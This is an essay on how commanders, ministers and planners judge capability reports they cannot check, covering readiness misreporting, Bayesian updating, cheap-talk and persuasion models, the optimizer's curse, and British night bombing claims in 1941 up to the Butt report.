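# How decision-makers judge reports of capability they cannot check

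## What it means to rely on a report one cannot check

A capability report is a statement of what a force, a plant, a device or a system can do now, or will be able to do by some date. Generals, planners, buyers and regulators regularly act on such reports, often with no means of testing them first. For example, a corps commander may have to decide overnight whether to attack in the morning. The headquarters of one of his divisions, two hundred kilometres away, reports that the division is ready. He cannot inspect the vehicles, start the engines or watch the gunners shoot before the moment for the attack has passed, so he has to rely on the message and what he knows about the people who sent it.

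The commander is the principal, meaning the person or body that must decide and depends on someone else's report. The division's headquarters is the reporter (economists say "agent"), meaning the subordinate, agency, laboratory or company that supplies the report. A report is unverifiable if the principal cannot check it before having to decide. Most capability reports are eventually tested, when the division attacks or somebody switches the machine on, but only after the principal has decided.

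The US Army faced a similar problem in the 1991 Gulf War, when it called up three National Guard brigades, made up of part-time soldiers, that had an assigned place in its war plans. Their commanders had rated them on the Army's readiness scale, on which C-1 is the highest rating. One brigade was rated C-2 for training, and its commander estimated that it needed 28 days to become fully trained. The other two were rated C-3, with estimates of 40 days, according to *Readiness of Guard Combat Brigades* (1998), a letter from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO had found in 1995 that the two brigades that completed the training took 91 and 106 days, and the Army estimated that they would have needed another 24 days before they could deploy. All three brigades were still in the United States when the war ended.

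Officials at the two headquarters above the brigades doubted the ratings, even after the brigades revised them, and ran their own assessments, according to a summary of GAO's 1998 letter, *National Guard*. They could do this because by then they could watch the brigades train. The corps commander with one night to decide cannot run a separate assessment.

### Why the check fails

A principal may lack the access, expertise or time to check a report. Lack of access is the simplest case, where someone else controls the thing being reported on or the figures about it. The economist William Niskanen built a theory of government budgets on this point. In his account, as Miller and Moe summarise it, a bureau dealing with a legislature has an effective monopoly on information about what its services really cost.

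Lack of expertise is a separate obstacle, because a minister who can visit every barracks in the country may still not know what a trained battalion looks like. The third is lack of time, which prevents even principals with access and expertise from checking everything. Brooks (2008), in *Shaping Strategy*, a study of how political leaders and their officers assess a country's military options, points out that officers know more than politicians through training and daily contact with the forces. A political leader who knows military matters well still has an economy and a foreign policy to run, and so must take the officers' word for much of what they report.

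It helps to know which obstacle prevents checking, because removing one can leave the others in place. An inspection visit gives access, but it doesn't help a visitor who can't interpret what they see. An expert hired to inspect on the principal's behalf supplies the missing knowledge, but the principal must then rely on the expert's report, and the expert has interests and blind spots too.

Misjudging a report of capability can do great harm. In May 1967 President Nasser of Egypt escalated a crisis with Israel while competing with his own military chief for control of military policy. Brooks writes that Nasser admitted going to war with a poor assessment of how his forces would do, and Egypt's part in the fighting ended in a day and a half. She argues that a state that overrates its forces makes demands its opponent would rather fight than grant, while one that underrates them may make unnecessary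 concessions. A principal therefore cannot avoid risk by assuming the worst. Brooks does not claim that sound assessment guarantees success; states with good information can still lose wars, and badly informed ones sometimes succeed by luck.

### How far a report should move belief

Suppose the corps commander has no view of his own and puts the chance that the division is ready at 50%. This is his prior, the probability he gives the claim before hearing the report. He knows from experience that headquarters of this sort report "ready" 95% of the time when their division is ready. They also report it 80% of the time when the division is not ready, because an unready division reflects badly on its general.

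If there were 200 such divisions and half were ready, 95 of the 100 ready ones would report "ready", and so would 80 of the 100 that were not. The commander would hear "ready" 175 times, and 95 of those reports would be true. A report of "ready" therefore raises the probability that a division is ready from 50% to only about 54%.

A report of "not ready", by contrast, would lower his belief that the division is ready from 50% to 20%, because he would hear it 25 times and 20 of those reports would come from divisions that really are unready.

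The size of each step depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a given report is if the claim is true than if it is false. For "ready" it is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. For "not ready" it is 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Multiplying even odds by 1.19 gives 1.19 to 1, which is the 54% above, and multiplying them by 0.25 gives 1 to 4, or 20%. The result also depends on the prior, so a commander who began 90% confident of readiness would still be 69% confident after hearing "not ready".

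A favorable report is stronger evidence when the reporter seldom sends it falsely. The 95% rate at which ready divisions report "ready" makes little difference here, since raising it to 100% would only raise the commander's belief after such a report from 54% to 56%. If unready divisions instead sent a false "ready" only 10% of the time, the same report would raise his belief to 90%.

It follows that a report against the reporter's interest carries more weight than one in its favour, a rule that courts and historians have long used. A general who gains by reporting "ready" will seldom report "not ready" unless he has to. The rule works only if the principal correctly identifies the reporter's interest. If the general wants to avoid the attack, "not ready" serves his interest, and his "ready" carries more weight. Economists have developed formal models of how an adviser's stake in the decision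 degrades the advice.

A regulation can bring the ratio down to 1, so that the report gives its reader no reason to revise their judgment. In 2011 GAO found that an Army rule required units just back from deployment to report one prescribed readiness level, whatever their actual condition. Headquarters could tell from the entry only that a unit had recently returned, not whether it was fit to deploy again. According to GAO's follow-up, the Army has since dropped the rule, and units now report their real level and record their stage in the deployment cycle in a separate field.

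The 80% in the example is invented, and good measurements of the real figure are hard to find, though some studies measure something similar. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014) describes a review of the records of 56 experienced software project managers, who wrote biased status reports 60% of the time and were more than twice as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic. The trade publication Defense Daily reported that an audit of ten Marine Corps squadrons found five commanders who had misreported how many of their aircraft were fit for missions, generally by claiming one to three too many. The auditors chose squadrons that happened to be available, so the result gives no rate for the Marine Corps as a whole. Neither finding directly measures how often units that report "ready" are not ready, which is what the commander needs to know.

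### Where the error comes in

The simplest source of error is lying, which need not be malicious. For *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Wong and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, held discussions with scores of officers about the reports they sent to their superiors. One captain recalled reporting his vehicles at 90% for months while believing that all of them would break down if he were told to move them the next day. He gave the figure no weight and saw it as a box to fill in on a slide. Wong and Gerras put much of the blame on the demands placed on officers. A War College count in 2002 had found that company commanders had 256 days available for 297 days of compulsory training. When a unit cannot comply and its commander cannot safely say so, the commander can only send a false report. The discussions show how this happens, but they were not a survey and do not show how often.

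Selective disclosure is harder to catch because the reporter passes on true results but leaves out the unfavourable ones. If a division holds ten gunnery trials, fails six and forwards only the four passes, an auditor who checks those four will find them all in order. To discover the omission, he would have to ask how many trials there were. One of Wong and Gerras's captains described a similar practice in property records, where a piece of plastic with the right serial number could count as an antenna. "We weren't lying," he said. The item was there, but the form did not cover whether it would work as an antenna.

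A reporter may also be sincerely wrong and never have had occasion to find out, like the British bomber crews in 1941 who were sure they had hit their targets. Accusing such a reporter of lying, or threatening to penalize him for it, does not help, because he believes he is telling the truth. He lacks a record that compares his earlier estimates with what happened.

Ignorance is unlikely to account for all of the error in the National Guard brigades' estimates of how many days they would need between call-up and deployment. GAO's *Army National Guard* (2000) explains that commanders rated their brigades mainly by personal judgment and were not required to use objective criteria or fixed training goals. A part-time officer who has never taken a brigade from call-up to deployment could honestly guess 40 days. But in 2000 brigades were still estimating 42 days or less, even though the results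 of the Gulf War, available for nine years, and a 1996 RAND Corporation study pointed to 70 or 80. Some brigade officials told GAO that they felt pressure to stay at or below 42 because a higher number meant a low rating. A single estimate can reflect both ignorance and pressure, and a decision-maker who sees only the number cannot separate them.

### What a chain of command does to a number

The remaining source of error is small adjustments that add up as a report passes up the chain of command. Suppose a unit has a true strength of 100, and its report passes through six levels, each of which adds 10% by rounding up and giving the unit the benefit of the doubt. The figure rises to 110, 121, 133, 146, 161 and finally 177. No officer has exaggerated by more than a tenth, and each could defend his adjustment, but commanders at the top see a force more than three-quarters larger than the real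 one. If each level had instead subtracted 10%, they would see 53.

Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, hypothesised that officials in every large organisation distort the information they pass upwards. Under common conditions, he argued, the distortions accumulate with the number of levels instead of cancelling out, so the people at the top get a picture that is too favourable and biased towards what they already believed. He deduced this from the assumption that officials act in their own interest at least part of the time, and the paper gives no data for it.

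Information also decays on the way up when nobody has a motive to distort it. At every relay, errors can enter as people phrase the message, send it, take it in and remember it. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings along a chain, each working from the previous person's version. After eighteen copies, a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat. The economist Oliver Williamson built the same idea into a model of the firm in 1967. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) illustrates the model with a simple calculation: if 90% of a message survives the first relay and 95% of that survives the second, 85.5% gets through. According to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, the economist Gordon Tullock also thought that error would grow exponentially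 with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message.

In 1980 the economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued instead that error grows only in proportion to the length of the chain (in the example above, ten points a level would give 160 rather than 177), and that good monitoring could limit it. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that no copy can be more faithful than its original. That seems right for a garbled word, which nobody further up the chain can restore without going back to the source. It is less convincing for a habitual exaggeration, because a colonel who knows that his battalions always add a tenth can correct for it.

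Something similar happens in the Pentagon, where one staff officer told Wong and Gerras that senior leaders are skeptical of the data they receive from below. Another, asked whether units sent in inaccurate figures, said he used to do it himself. But it is hard to know how much to discount the figures. If each of six levels might add between 0 and 20% to the figure it receives, a final figure of 177 is compatible with a true strength anywhere from 59 to 177. Units that report honestly also get the same discount as the rest.

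The time a report takes to move up the chain of command can also make it less reliable. One colonel described a brigade whose report was due on a Friday. The battalions therefore had to report on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday, so the companies were describing events that had not happened yet. Everyone involved, including the battalion commander, knew this.

One rough way to test a chain of reports is to bypass it and talk to the people at the bottom. GAO's *Military Readiness* (1997) reports that in the 1990s congressional staff visiting American units heard concerns very different from the official assessments that went up through the service headquarters to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Soldiers talking to a visitor from Congress may have their own reasons to complain, so the gap does not by itself prove the official ratings wrong. But it does show that the endorsement of several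 headquarters adds little. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the readiness level as the unit commander's own assessment, and it remains one person's opinion if five offices forward it without looking at the unit.

### Which way the bias runs

Most of these errors overstate the reporter's capability, but reporters also understate it when that benefits them. Factory managers in a planned economy had reason to hide capacity, because a good year brought a harder target the next year. Wong and Gerras heard of units that arrived in a war zone and immediately declared shortages of everything, so that the Army would replace equipment they had never lost.

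The same reporter can even switch from understating to overstating within a single tour of duty. American commanders had to rate the readiness of local partner forces, and colonels told Wong and Gerras that the ratings followed the American deployment calendar more closely than the state of the local troops. A newly arrived commander rated his partners low, often red. By the time he left, their rating had risen through yellow to green, and his successor marked them down again. The low first rating let each commander show improvement during his tour. A headquarters that cut every rating by a fixed percentage would have made the early ones less accurate. It would have learned much more by comparing the ratings with the dates on which commanders changed over.

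## How a stake in the decision changes what a report is worth

The corps commander knew from experience that four in five unready divisions still report "ready", and he took that rate as given. Economists instead start from the reporter's goal. They assume the principal knows that goal, then work out which reports the reporter will send and which the principal will believe. Their models are small enough to solve by hand.

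### Cheap talk

Suppose a minister has to decide how much money to give a radar project. The director of the laboratory knows the radar's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, but to the minister every value is equally likely. The right budget, on the same scale, equals the radar's quality. Her loss is the square of the difference between the two, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The director's loss is calculated the same way, except that he wants the budget to be 0.1 above the quality. He can only send her a message, which is free to send and binds nobody, and she cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk.

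He cannot simply report the number. If the minister believed him, a director with a radar of 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the budget he wants. She knows this and would subtract 0.1, so he would report 0.7, and so on. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out where this ends. In an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, the reporter in effect discloses only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

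Try two messages, "low" for a radar below some cut c and "high" for one above it. When the minister hears "low", she knows only that the quality lies between 0 and c, and the budget with the smallest expected loss is the middle of that range, c/2. After "high" it is (1 + c)/2. A director whose radar sits exactly at the cut must find the two messages equally good, because otherwise directors just to one side of it would switch. He does so when the budget he wants, c + 0.1, lies halfway between the two budgets on offer:

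c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 0.25

This gives c = 0.3. The minister spends 0.15 after a report of "low" and 0.65 after a report of "high". A director with a radar of quality 0.25 wants a budget of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he admits that the radar is poor.

Three messages will not work. The same condition has to hold at every cut, which makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three intervals would therefore need a total length of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. With a bias of 0.05, three messages are possible, with cuts at about 0.13 and 0.47. With two messages, the cut is at 0.5 minus twice the bias, so it falls as the bias grows and reaches zero at a bias of 0.25. At that bias or above, the minister learns nothing and spends 0.5 whatever the director tells her.

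"Low" is the more informative of the two surviving messages. It places the radar within 0.15 of the minister's budget, while "high" covers seven-tenths of the scale. This matches the old rule that statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. In the model, the favourable report also gets vaguer as the reporter's stake grows.

The director loses by this too. The minister's expected loss is 0.083 if she hears nothing and 0.031 with the two messages. His loss is always 0.01 higher than hers, so with the two messages it is 0.041. A binding promise to tell the truth would have reduced it to 0.01. He doesn't get a bigger budget on average either, because she allows for his bias.

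Two messages are also the best the pair can do here. There is always another equilibrium, in which the minister ignores every message and the director, knowing this, has no reason to choose his words carefully. The minister could do better with a second reporter whose bias runs the other way, or with evidence that the director can withhold but not fake. *Noisy talk*, a paper by economists at Pittsburgh and Edinburgh, shows that in this same setting a small chance of garbling the message can also leave the parties better off at almost every level of bias. So errors introduced as messages pass up a hierarchy need not always do harm, though few organisations could control them precisely enough to benefit.

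*War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis 2021, preliminary draft) applies cheap talk to military strength. An intelligence agency knows whether its own country's army is strong, medium or too weak to win, and it wants war more than the country's leader does. Even the agency doesn't want war when the army is weak, so the leader can believe a report of "weak". But if the army is medium, the agency gains by reporting "strong", because the leader will then demand too much and the opponent will fight. The leader can therefore infer from a report of "strong" only that the army isn't weak.

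Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong army wins three times in four and a medium one half the time, that war costs each side 5% of what is at stake, and that after a report of "strong" the two are equally likely. The leader can demand 55% and be sure of getting it. If he demands 80%, he gets it when his army is strong, but when it is medium he gets a war worth 45% to him on average. The gamble averages 62.5%, so he takes it, and half the time it ends in a war he would have avoided had he known the truth. He can end up fighting even though he knows the odds exactly, unlike the states Brooks described, which overrate their forces and demand too much. The model requires an opponent who knows the army's strength better than its own leader does. Davis calls that assumption implausible and makes it only to isolate the effect.

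### What people do with cheap talk in the laboratory

The reporters and principals in these models reason perfectly and care only about their payoffs. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003; journal version 2006), Cai and Wang tested the theory on people, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9). The sender sent a message about the number to a receiver, who picked an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the number, while the sender earned most if the action exceeded it by a fixed amount that both players knew. No two players met twice, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

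The table gives the correlations that theory predicts for the most informative equilibrium, followed by those that Cai and Wang found. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together, and 0 means that neither helps predict the other.

| Gap | Truth and message (predicted / found) | Message and action (predicted / found) | Truth and action (predicted / found) |
|---|---|---|---|
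| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

Every column falls as the gap widens, as the theory predicts. But at gaps of 1.2 and above, senders revealed more than the theory predicts, and receivers relied on them more. At a gap of 4, the messages should have been worthless, but when a sender reported "5", the secret number averaged 3.25, and in 44% of those cases it was 1. Senders exaggerated a lot, but a receiver who knew the pattern could still have used their reports.

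The actual receivers used the messages so badly at that gap that they earned 65.8 points a round on average, when ignoring every message and always choosing 5 would have earned them 71.6. Senders earned 36.9, more than the predicted 29.5. Some senders always told the truth while others lied, and some receivers always believed the messages while others discounted them. Because the computer paired them at random, trusting receivers sometimes chose too high a number after a lie, and sceptical receivers sometimes discounted a true report. This is probably why actions followed the truth less closely than predicted at gaps of 1.2 and 2, even though the messages were more informative than predicted. In one session of 31 rounds at the widest gap, Cai and Wang saw no clear sign of learning.

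Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found that players in Taiwan also told the truth more often than theory predicts, although their behaviour came closer to the theory in a simpler game with three secret numbers. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, look back on 25 years of such experiments and treat this overcommunication as an established regularity. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, had teams make the decisions in order to separate the possible causes. They found that the vast majority of strategic truth-telling about private information was also the best reply to what the senders believed, so it need not come from a dislike of lying. If that holds outside the laboratory, a reporter's honesty could fade if he comes to expect a different response from the principal.

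The model is therefore somewhat reliable about the direction of the effect, but much less so about its size. Reports do become less informative as the reporter's and the principal's interests diverge. But the prediction that they eventually become worthless has failed in every test on students, so a minister who ignored everything a biased laboratory sent her would probably be wasting information. The experiments also suggest that she is more likely to believe too much than too little. It is hard to say how far these results apply to generals and laboratory directors, who have careers at stake and deal with the same principals for years. Those conditions could make them more truthful or simply better at shading the truth.

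### Choosing the test

The laboratory director may be able to offer a test result, which is better evidence than his word. Suppose that the radar either works or does not, and that he and the minister both put the chance that it works at 0.3. She will fund it if she comes to put that chance at 0.5 or higher. The director must publish whatever the test shows, and she knows exactly how the test works, but he chooses which test to run.

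Without a test, the minister never funds the radar. With a perfect test, she funds it 30% of the time. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how the director can double that rate, using the same numbers for a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run to persuade a judge. The director chooses a test that passes every working radar and three in seven of those that don't work. Out of 100 radars, all 30 that work pass, and so do 30 of the 70 that don't. A radar that passes therefore has exactly a 50% chance of working, which is enough for the minister to fund it, so she funds the project 60% of the time.

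In the terms used for the corps commander, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which raises her prior odds of 3 to 7 to even odds. She does best by funding a radar that passes, even though she knows that the director designed the test to get his money.

The director can gain from the test because the minister approves once her belief reaches 0.5. Her average belief stays at 0.3, since it rises to 0.5 60% of the time and falls to 0 the other 40%. A fall doesn't hurt the director, because she would have refused without the test, and a rise beyond 0.5 doesn't help him, because she already approves at that point. So he passes as many faulty radars alongside the 30 working ones as he can while keeping her belief after a pass at 0.5. The highest chance of approval he can get is the prior divided by the threshold, 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

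The minister gains nothing from the director's test. Without a test, she refuses every radar and is right 70 times in 100. With the director's test, she is right on 30 of the 60 radars she funds and all 40 she refuses, which is again 70. A perfect test would have made her right every time. An official who cited the director's test as evidence of careful procurement would be citing a real published result from a known method, but the test would not have improved her decisions overall.

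She could commit in advance to fund a radar only if she is at least 90% sure it works. The director would then do best to choose a test that passes only one in 21 failing radars. She would fund a third of the time and make the right decision in about 97 cases out of 100. But she would find this rule hard to keep. If a pass left her only 60% sure, she would still want to fund the radar, and a director who expected her to give in would go back to the lax test.

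Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result once he has it. That assumption fits a trial run in the open under agreed rules, but not the division that held ten gunnery trials and forwarded only the four passes. In Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, a reporter whose goals are closer to the principal's conveys more information. When the reporter picks the test, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, closer goals can mean that he conveys less. A minister who appoints a sympathetic director may therefore get franker conversation from him without getting harder tests.

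### Yes-men

So far the reporter has wanted a particular decision. He may instead care only about getting a good appraisal, whatever the principal decides. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this alone can distort his reports.

The trouble starts when a department head reasonably wants to make her analysts work. Suppose a device is as likely to work as not, and no one will know whether it does for years. The head has a hunch that is right 70% of the time. A careful analyst reaches a finding that is right 80% of the time, while one who does no work can only guess. The head can't see how hard an analyst works or wait years to appraise him, but she can compare his finding with her own view. A careful analyst who doesn't know her view will agree with it 62% of the time, because both tend to be right, while one who guesses will agree 50% of the time. A bonus or promotion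 for agreement therefore rewards effort, although only a little.

Once an analyst has some idea of what the decision-maker thinks, he can raise his chance of promotion by leaning towards her view. If he knows her view for certain, he can agree every time without doing any work. Suppose she is 70% confident that the device works. An honest analyst's agreement should raise her confidence to about 90%, and his disagreement should lower it to about 37%, which would reverse her decision. Agreement from an analyst who only repeats her view should leave her at 70%. If she mistakes it for an independent finding, she will go to 90% anyway, and she will never hear the disagreement that would have stopped her.

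In Prendergast's model, workers feel an urge to conform because the firm needs to get effort from them but can judge them only by opinion. Nobody has to be vain or enjoy flattery. Firms must trade off hard work against honesty, and some do best to give up incentive pay altogether so that workers will tell them the truth. He also expects decisions to move towards the top, which makes sense if subordinates mostly repeat the boss's opinion back to her.

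Ewerhart and Schmitz show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an employer need not choose between effort and honesty. A suitably designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can make the worker both exert effort and report truthfully. Planned economies tried bonus formulas with a similar aim. This weakens Prendergast's result as a claim about what is possible. It seems to weaken it less as a description of offices and headquarters, where promotion usually depends on a superior's general impression rather than a written formula.

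Pandering can also arise without any appraisal. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows how good several projects are and ranks them just as the principal would. Their interests differ only because she might prefer to fund none of them, and he gives no weight to what she would gain by that. So he leans towards the project that will look better to her once he has recommended it, even when another would be better for both of them. A laboratory director who thinks an unfamiliar design is the best of three may still recommend the conventional one, because a minister who doubts the unfamiliar design might fund nothing.

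### Picking the best of several honest estimates

The principal can expect disappointment even when no one has a motive to mislead. Suppose ten laboratories each propose a project, all ten projects are equally good, and each laboratory sends an honest estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low. If the minister picks the project with the highest estimate, she picks the one whose estimate errs most on the high side, so the project will probably fall short of that estimate.

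Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated how much the highest of several estimates overstates a project's value. When the projects are of equal value and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the higher of two estimates is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of an error). The figure is 0.85 for three projects, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. If every project is worth 100 and estimates typically miss by 10, the highest of ten estimates will average about 115, even though none of the ten laboratories is biased.

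This happens even when the projects differ in true value. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the winner with the project that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best project's, because it won, and its true value is no higher than the best project's. So the winner's estimate overshoots its true value by at least as much as the best project's estimate does, and the best project's error averages zero. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone reasons or what they want, so the experiments on cheap talk don't affect it.

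Real differences between projects reduce the overshoot, because the best one then wins more often on merit, but they reduce it less than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three projects spaced one standard deviation apart, their 2006 paper put the expected disappointment at 0.22. After a reader found an error in the simulation, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure to 0.54. At that spacing the minister picks the truly best project 73% of the time and still expects too much of it. Shared errors also reduce the overshoot. If all ten laboratories rely on the same wrong price for a component, the mistake gives none of them an advantage, though it can still make every estimate wrong.

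The remedy is to pull each estimate back towards the prior. If the errors and the true values both follow bell curves:

corrected value = prior average + w × (estimate − prior average)

w = (spread of true values)² / [(spread of true values)² + (typical error)²]

Suppose that projects of this sort average 100, that their true values typically differ from that average by 10, and that estimates typically miss the true value by 10. Then w is 100/200, or one half. The highest of ten estimates will be about 122 on average, and the formula lowers it to 111, which is what such a project will deliver on average. If the projects all had the same true value, w would be zero, and the minister should expect 100 from the winner whatever its estimate.

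When all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction doesn't change their order. Daniel Feiler, a business professor who studies this kind of over-optimism, gave advice that fits this case in The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler* (2017). He suggested choosing the option you think will be best, then curbing your expectations for it. When some estimates are noisier than others, the order can change. An estimate of 130 that typically misses by 20 shrinks to 106, while one of 115 that typically misses by 5 shrinks to 112. The minister should pick the second, but a contest that rewarded the highest number would have given her the first.

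Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from, and a wrong one does harm. If true values vary by 20 rather than 10, the estimate of 122 should come down only to about 117, and a minister who cut it to 111 might turn down an outstanding project. Smith and Winkler propose estimating the prior from the estimates themselves, an approach that *The optimizer's curse (2026)*, a post on a statistics blog, also finds in a 2007 article. If ten estimates spread by about 14 and each typically misses by 10, the true values must spread by about 10, because 14² is roughly 10² + 10². With only ten estimates, the result is rough.

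The minister also has to see all ten. If one director makes ten estimates and forwards only the best, the formula still works as long as she already knows the prior and the typical error. Otherwise, she can't work them out from one estimate and would have to ask him for the other nine.

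## British night bombing in 1941: crews who believed their own reports

After France fell in 1940, Britain could strike directly at Germany only with Bomber Command, the long-range bomber force of the Royal Air Force (RAF). German fighters had shot down so many of its aircraft in daylight that from April 1940 the heavy bombers flew mainly at night. Winston Churchill's ministers and the heads of the armed forces had to choose the targets and decide how much of British industry should build more bombers. Both decisions depended on what the bombers could hit, which the ministers and commanders judged mostly from the crews' reports.

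### What the crews reported

When a bomber landed, an intelligence officer questioned the crew about where they had been and what they had seen. Headquarters compiled the answers into a summary of each night's work. On 7 October 1940, with little moonlight, 33 crews reported completing an attack on Berlin. They described bombs falling on or around particular power stations and railway yards, and fires visible from 100 miles away. The summaries seldom mentioned trouble finding the target. Reports from agents and neutral travellers seemed to confirm the summaries. According to one of these reports, bombing had affected a quarter of Germany's productive capacity.

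A camera in the bomber could have shown where the plane was when it dropped its bombs, but in January 1941 the command had only 22 of the 168 night cameras it was supposed to have. Daylight photographs taken after the raids were few and small until a flight of fast Spitfires took over the work in November 1940.

The crews' mistakes were understandable. They navigated largely by dead reckoning, working out their position from speed, heading, time flown and wind. If the wind differed from the forecast by 20 miles an hour, an aircraft could be 60 miles off course after three hours, unless the navigator found a landmark to correct by. But flights early in the war had shown that crews above about 4,000 feet could not make out separate buildings even by moonlight, and searchlights dazzled anyone below 12,000 feet. A crew that arrived on time and bombed a fire might be bombing a German decoy or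 a fire that another crew had started in the wrong place.

Nothing that happened after a raid corrected the crews' beliefs. Arthur Coningham, who commanded one of the bomber groups, wrote in December 1940 that some crews had been 100 miles out. Crews who couldn't find their own airfields on the way home were nearly always sure they had found the target. "I have little idea of what the Whitleys do," he admitted of his own aircraft.

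Sometimes the reports contradicted one another. On 7 November 1940, Wellington crews sent to bomb the Krupp arms works at Essen described continuous explosions and fires still visible 60 miles away. Crews in Hampdens, another type of bomber, began arriving while the Wellingtons were still attacking, and all but one saw only bomb bursts. The Wellingtons' group backed its own crews and concluded that the Hampdens had missed Essen. The only photograph anyone mentioned came from a Wellington and showed some woods, which the group called "not operationally important". An adviser who toured the bomber stations that winter heard hints at every one that other squadrons' claims were inaccurate.

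### What ministers heard

In December 1940 a committee told the War Cabinet that 539 tons of bombs had cut Germany's output of synthetic oil by 15%, though it called the estimate tentative. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, then proposed to destroy all 17 main synthetic oil plants. He estimated that each plant would have to be hit by the bomb loads of 100 aircraft, and that half the aircraft sent would find the target. That meant 200 sorties (flights by single aircraft) for each plant, or 3,400 in total over four months.

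The RAF already had less hopeful figures. In October Sir Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, had written privately to the Air Ministry, which ran the RAF, that between one in three and one in five of his aircraft found their main target. If one in five did, Portal's plan would need 8,500 sorties. In November a conference of navigation officers heard an estimate of 35%. The crews sincerely believed their mistaken reports, but somebody above them chose the most favourable of the available figures.

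The plan also assumed that bombs would miss by an average of only 300 yards. On 24 December a Spitfire photographed two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen on which crews claimed to have dropped about 260 tons of bombs. Neither plant had suffered major damage. The report on the photographs went to Portal and Peirse on 28 December, the day before Portal submitted his figures. In January Portal still assured Churchill that the plan was based on actual experience of night operations, and ministers approved the plan.

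Bomber Command's oil adviser had already discounted such photographs in September, when he wrote that a target must have suffered in proportion to the bombs dropped over it, however little damage a photograph showed. Under that rule, no photograph could count as evidence against the crews' reports.

By April 1941 the Air Staff, the RAF's planners, had raised their estimate of the average miss to about 1,000 yards, which meant the same bombs would fall over roughly eleven times the area they had previously assumed. By then bad weather and the U-boat war had drawn the bombers away from oil targets, so the oil plan never visibly failed. In July new orders sent the bombers against railway yards in and around the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, on the assumption that they would miss by 600 yards in good moonlight.

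### Butt's comparison

Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted that the crews were finding their targets. His statistical section served the Prime Minister, not the RAF. In August 1941 he had David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet's secretariat, compare the crews' claims with photographs from their aircraft.

Butt examined 633 photographs from more than 500 sorties between 2 June and 25 July, although his report gave the number as 650, which Wakelam (2011) repeats in *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*. If the ground in a photograph was recognisable, he worked out where it had been taken and compared that place with the target or with the navigator's calculated position. He counted an aircraft as successful if it came within five miles of the target.

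| Aircraft listed as having attacked their target | Share within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| No moon | 1 in 15 |

This was a generous test, because a circle with a radius of five miles covers more than 75 square miles. Many of the aircraft that passed the test would still have bombed open country.

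The table also leaves out crews who admitted that they had not attacked the target, about a third of all those sent. Of every 100 crews sent, about 67 claimed an attack and only about 22 came within five miles of the target. If none of the crews who admitted failure had got that close, 45 of the 78 crews that failed still reported success. A claim therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.75. It raised the chance that the crew had reached the area from 22% to 33%, although planners had treated it as close to proof.

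Butt's comparison worked because the camera recorded a place regardless of what the crew believed, and he did not answer to anyone whose results were in question. Photographs alone had not been enough at Essen or Gelsenkirchen, where the people who received them had a plan or a group's reputation to defend. It is hard to say how much Butt's independence mattered, since he also had far more photographs than anyone had in 1940.

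The photographs were imperfect evidence. If an aircraft banked as the shutter opened, the camera would photograph ground off to one side, and a late flare could also make a picture misleading. Butt could not identify the location of some pictures, and crews had taken nearly half of the photographs at times other than when they bombed. He acknowledged these problems but thought the broad result was sound.

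### The RAF's objections

Peirse didn't believe the figure. He wrote that at that rate his force could not have caused the damage it was known to have caused. But much of the evidence for that damage came from crews and agents, so he was defending doubtful reports with other doubtful reports.

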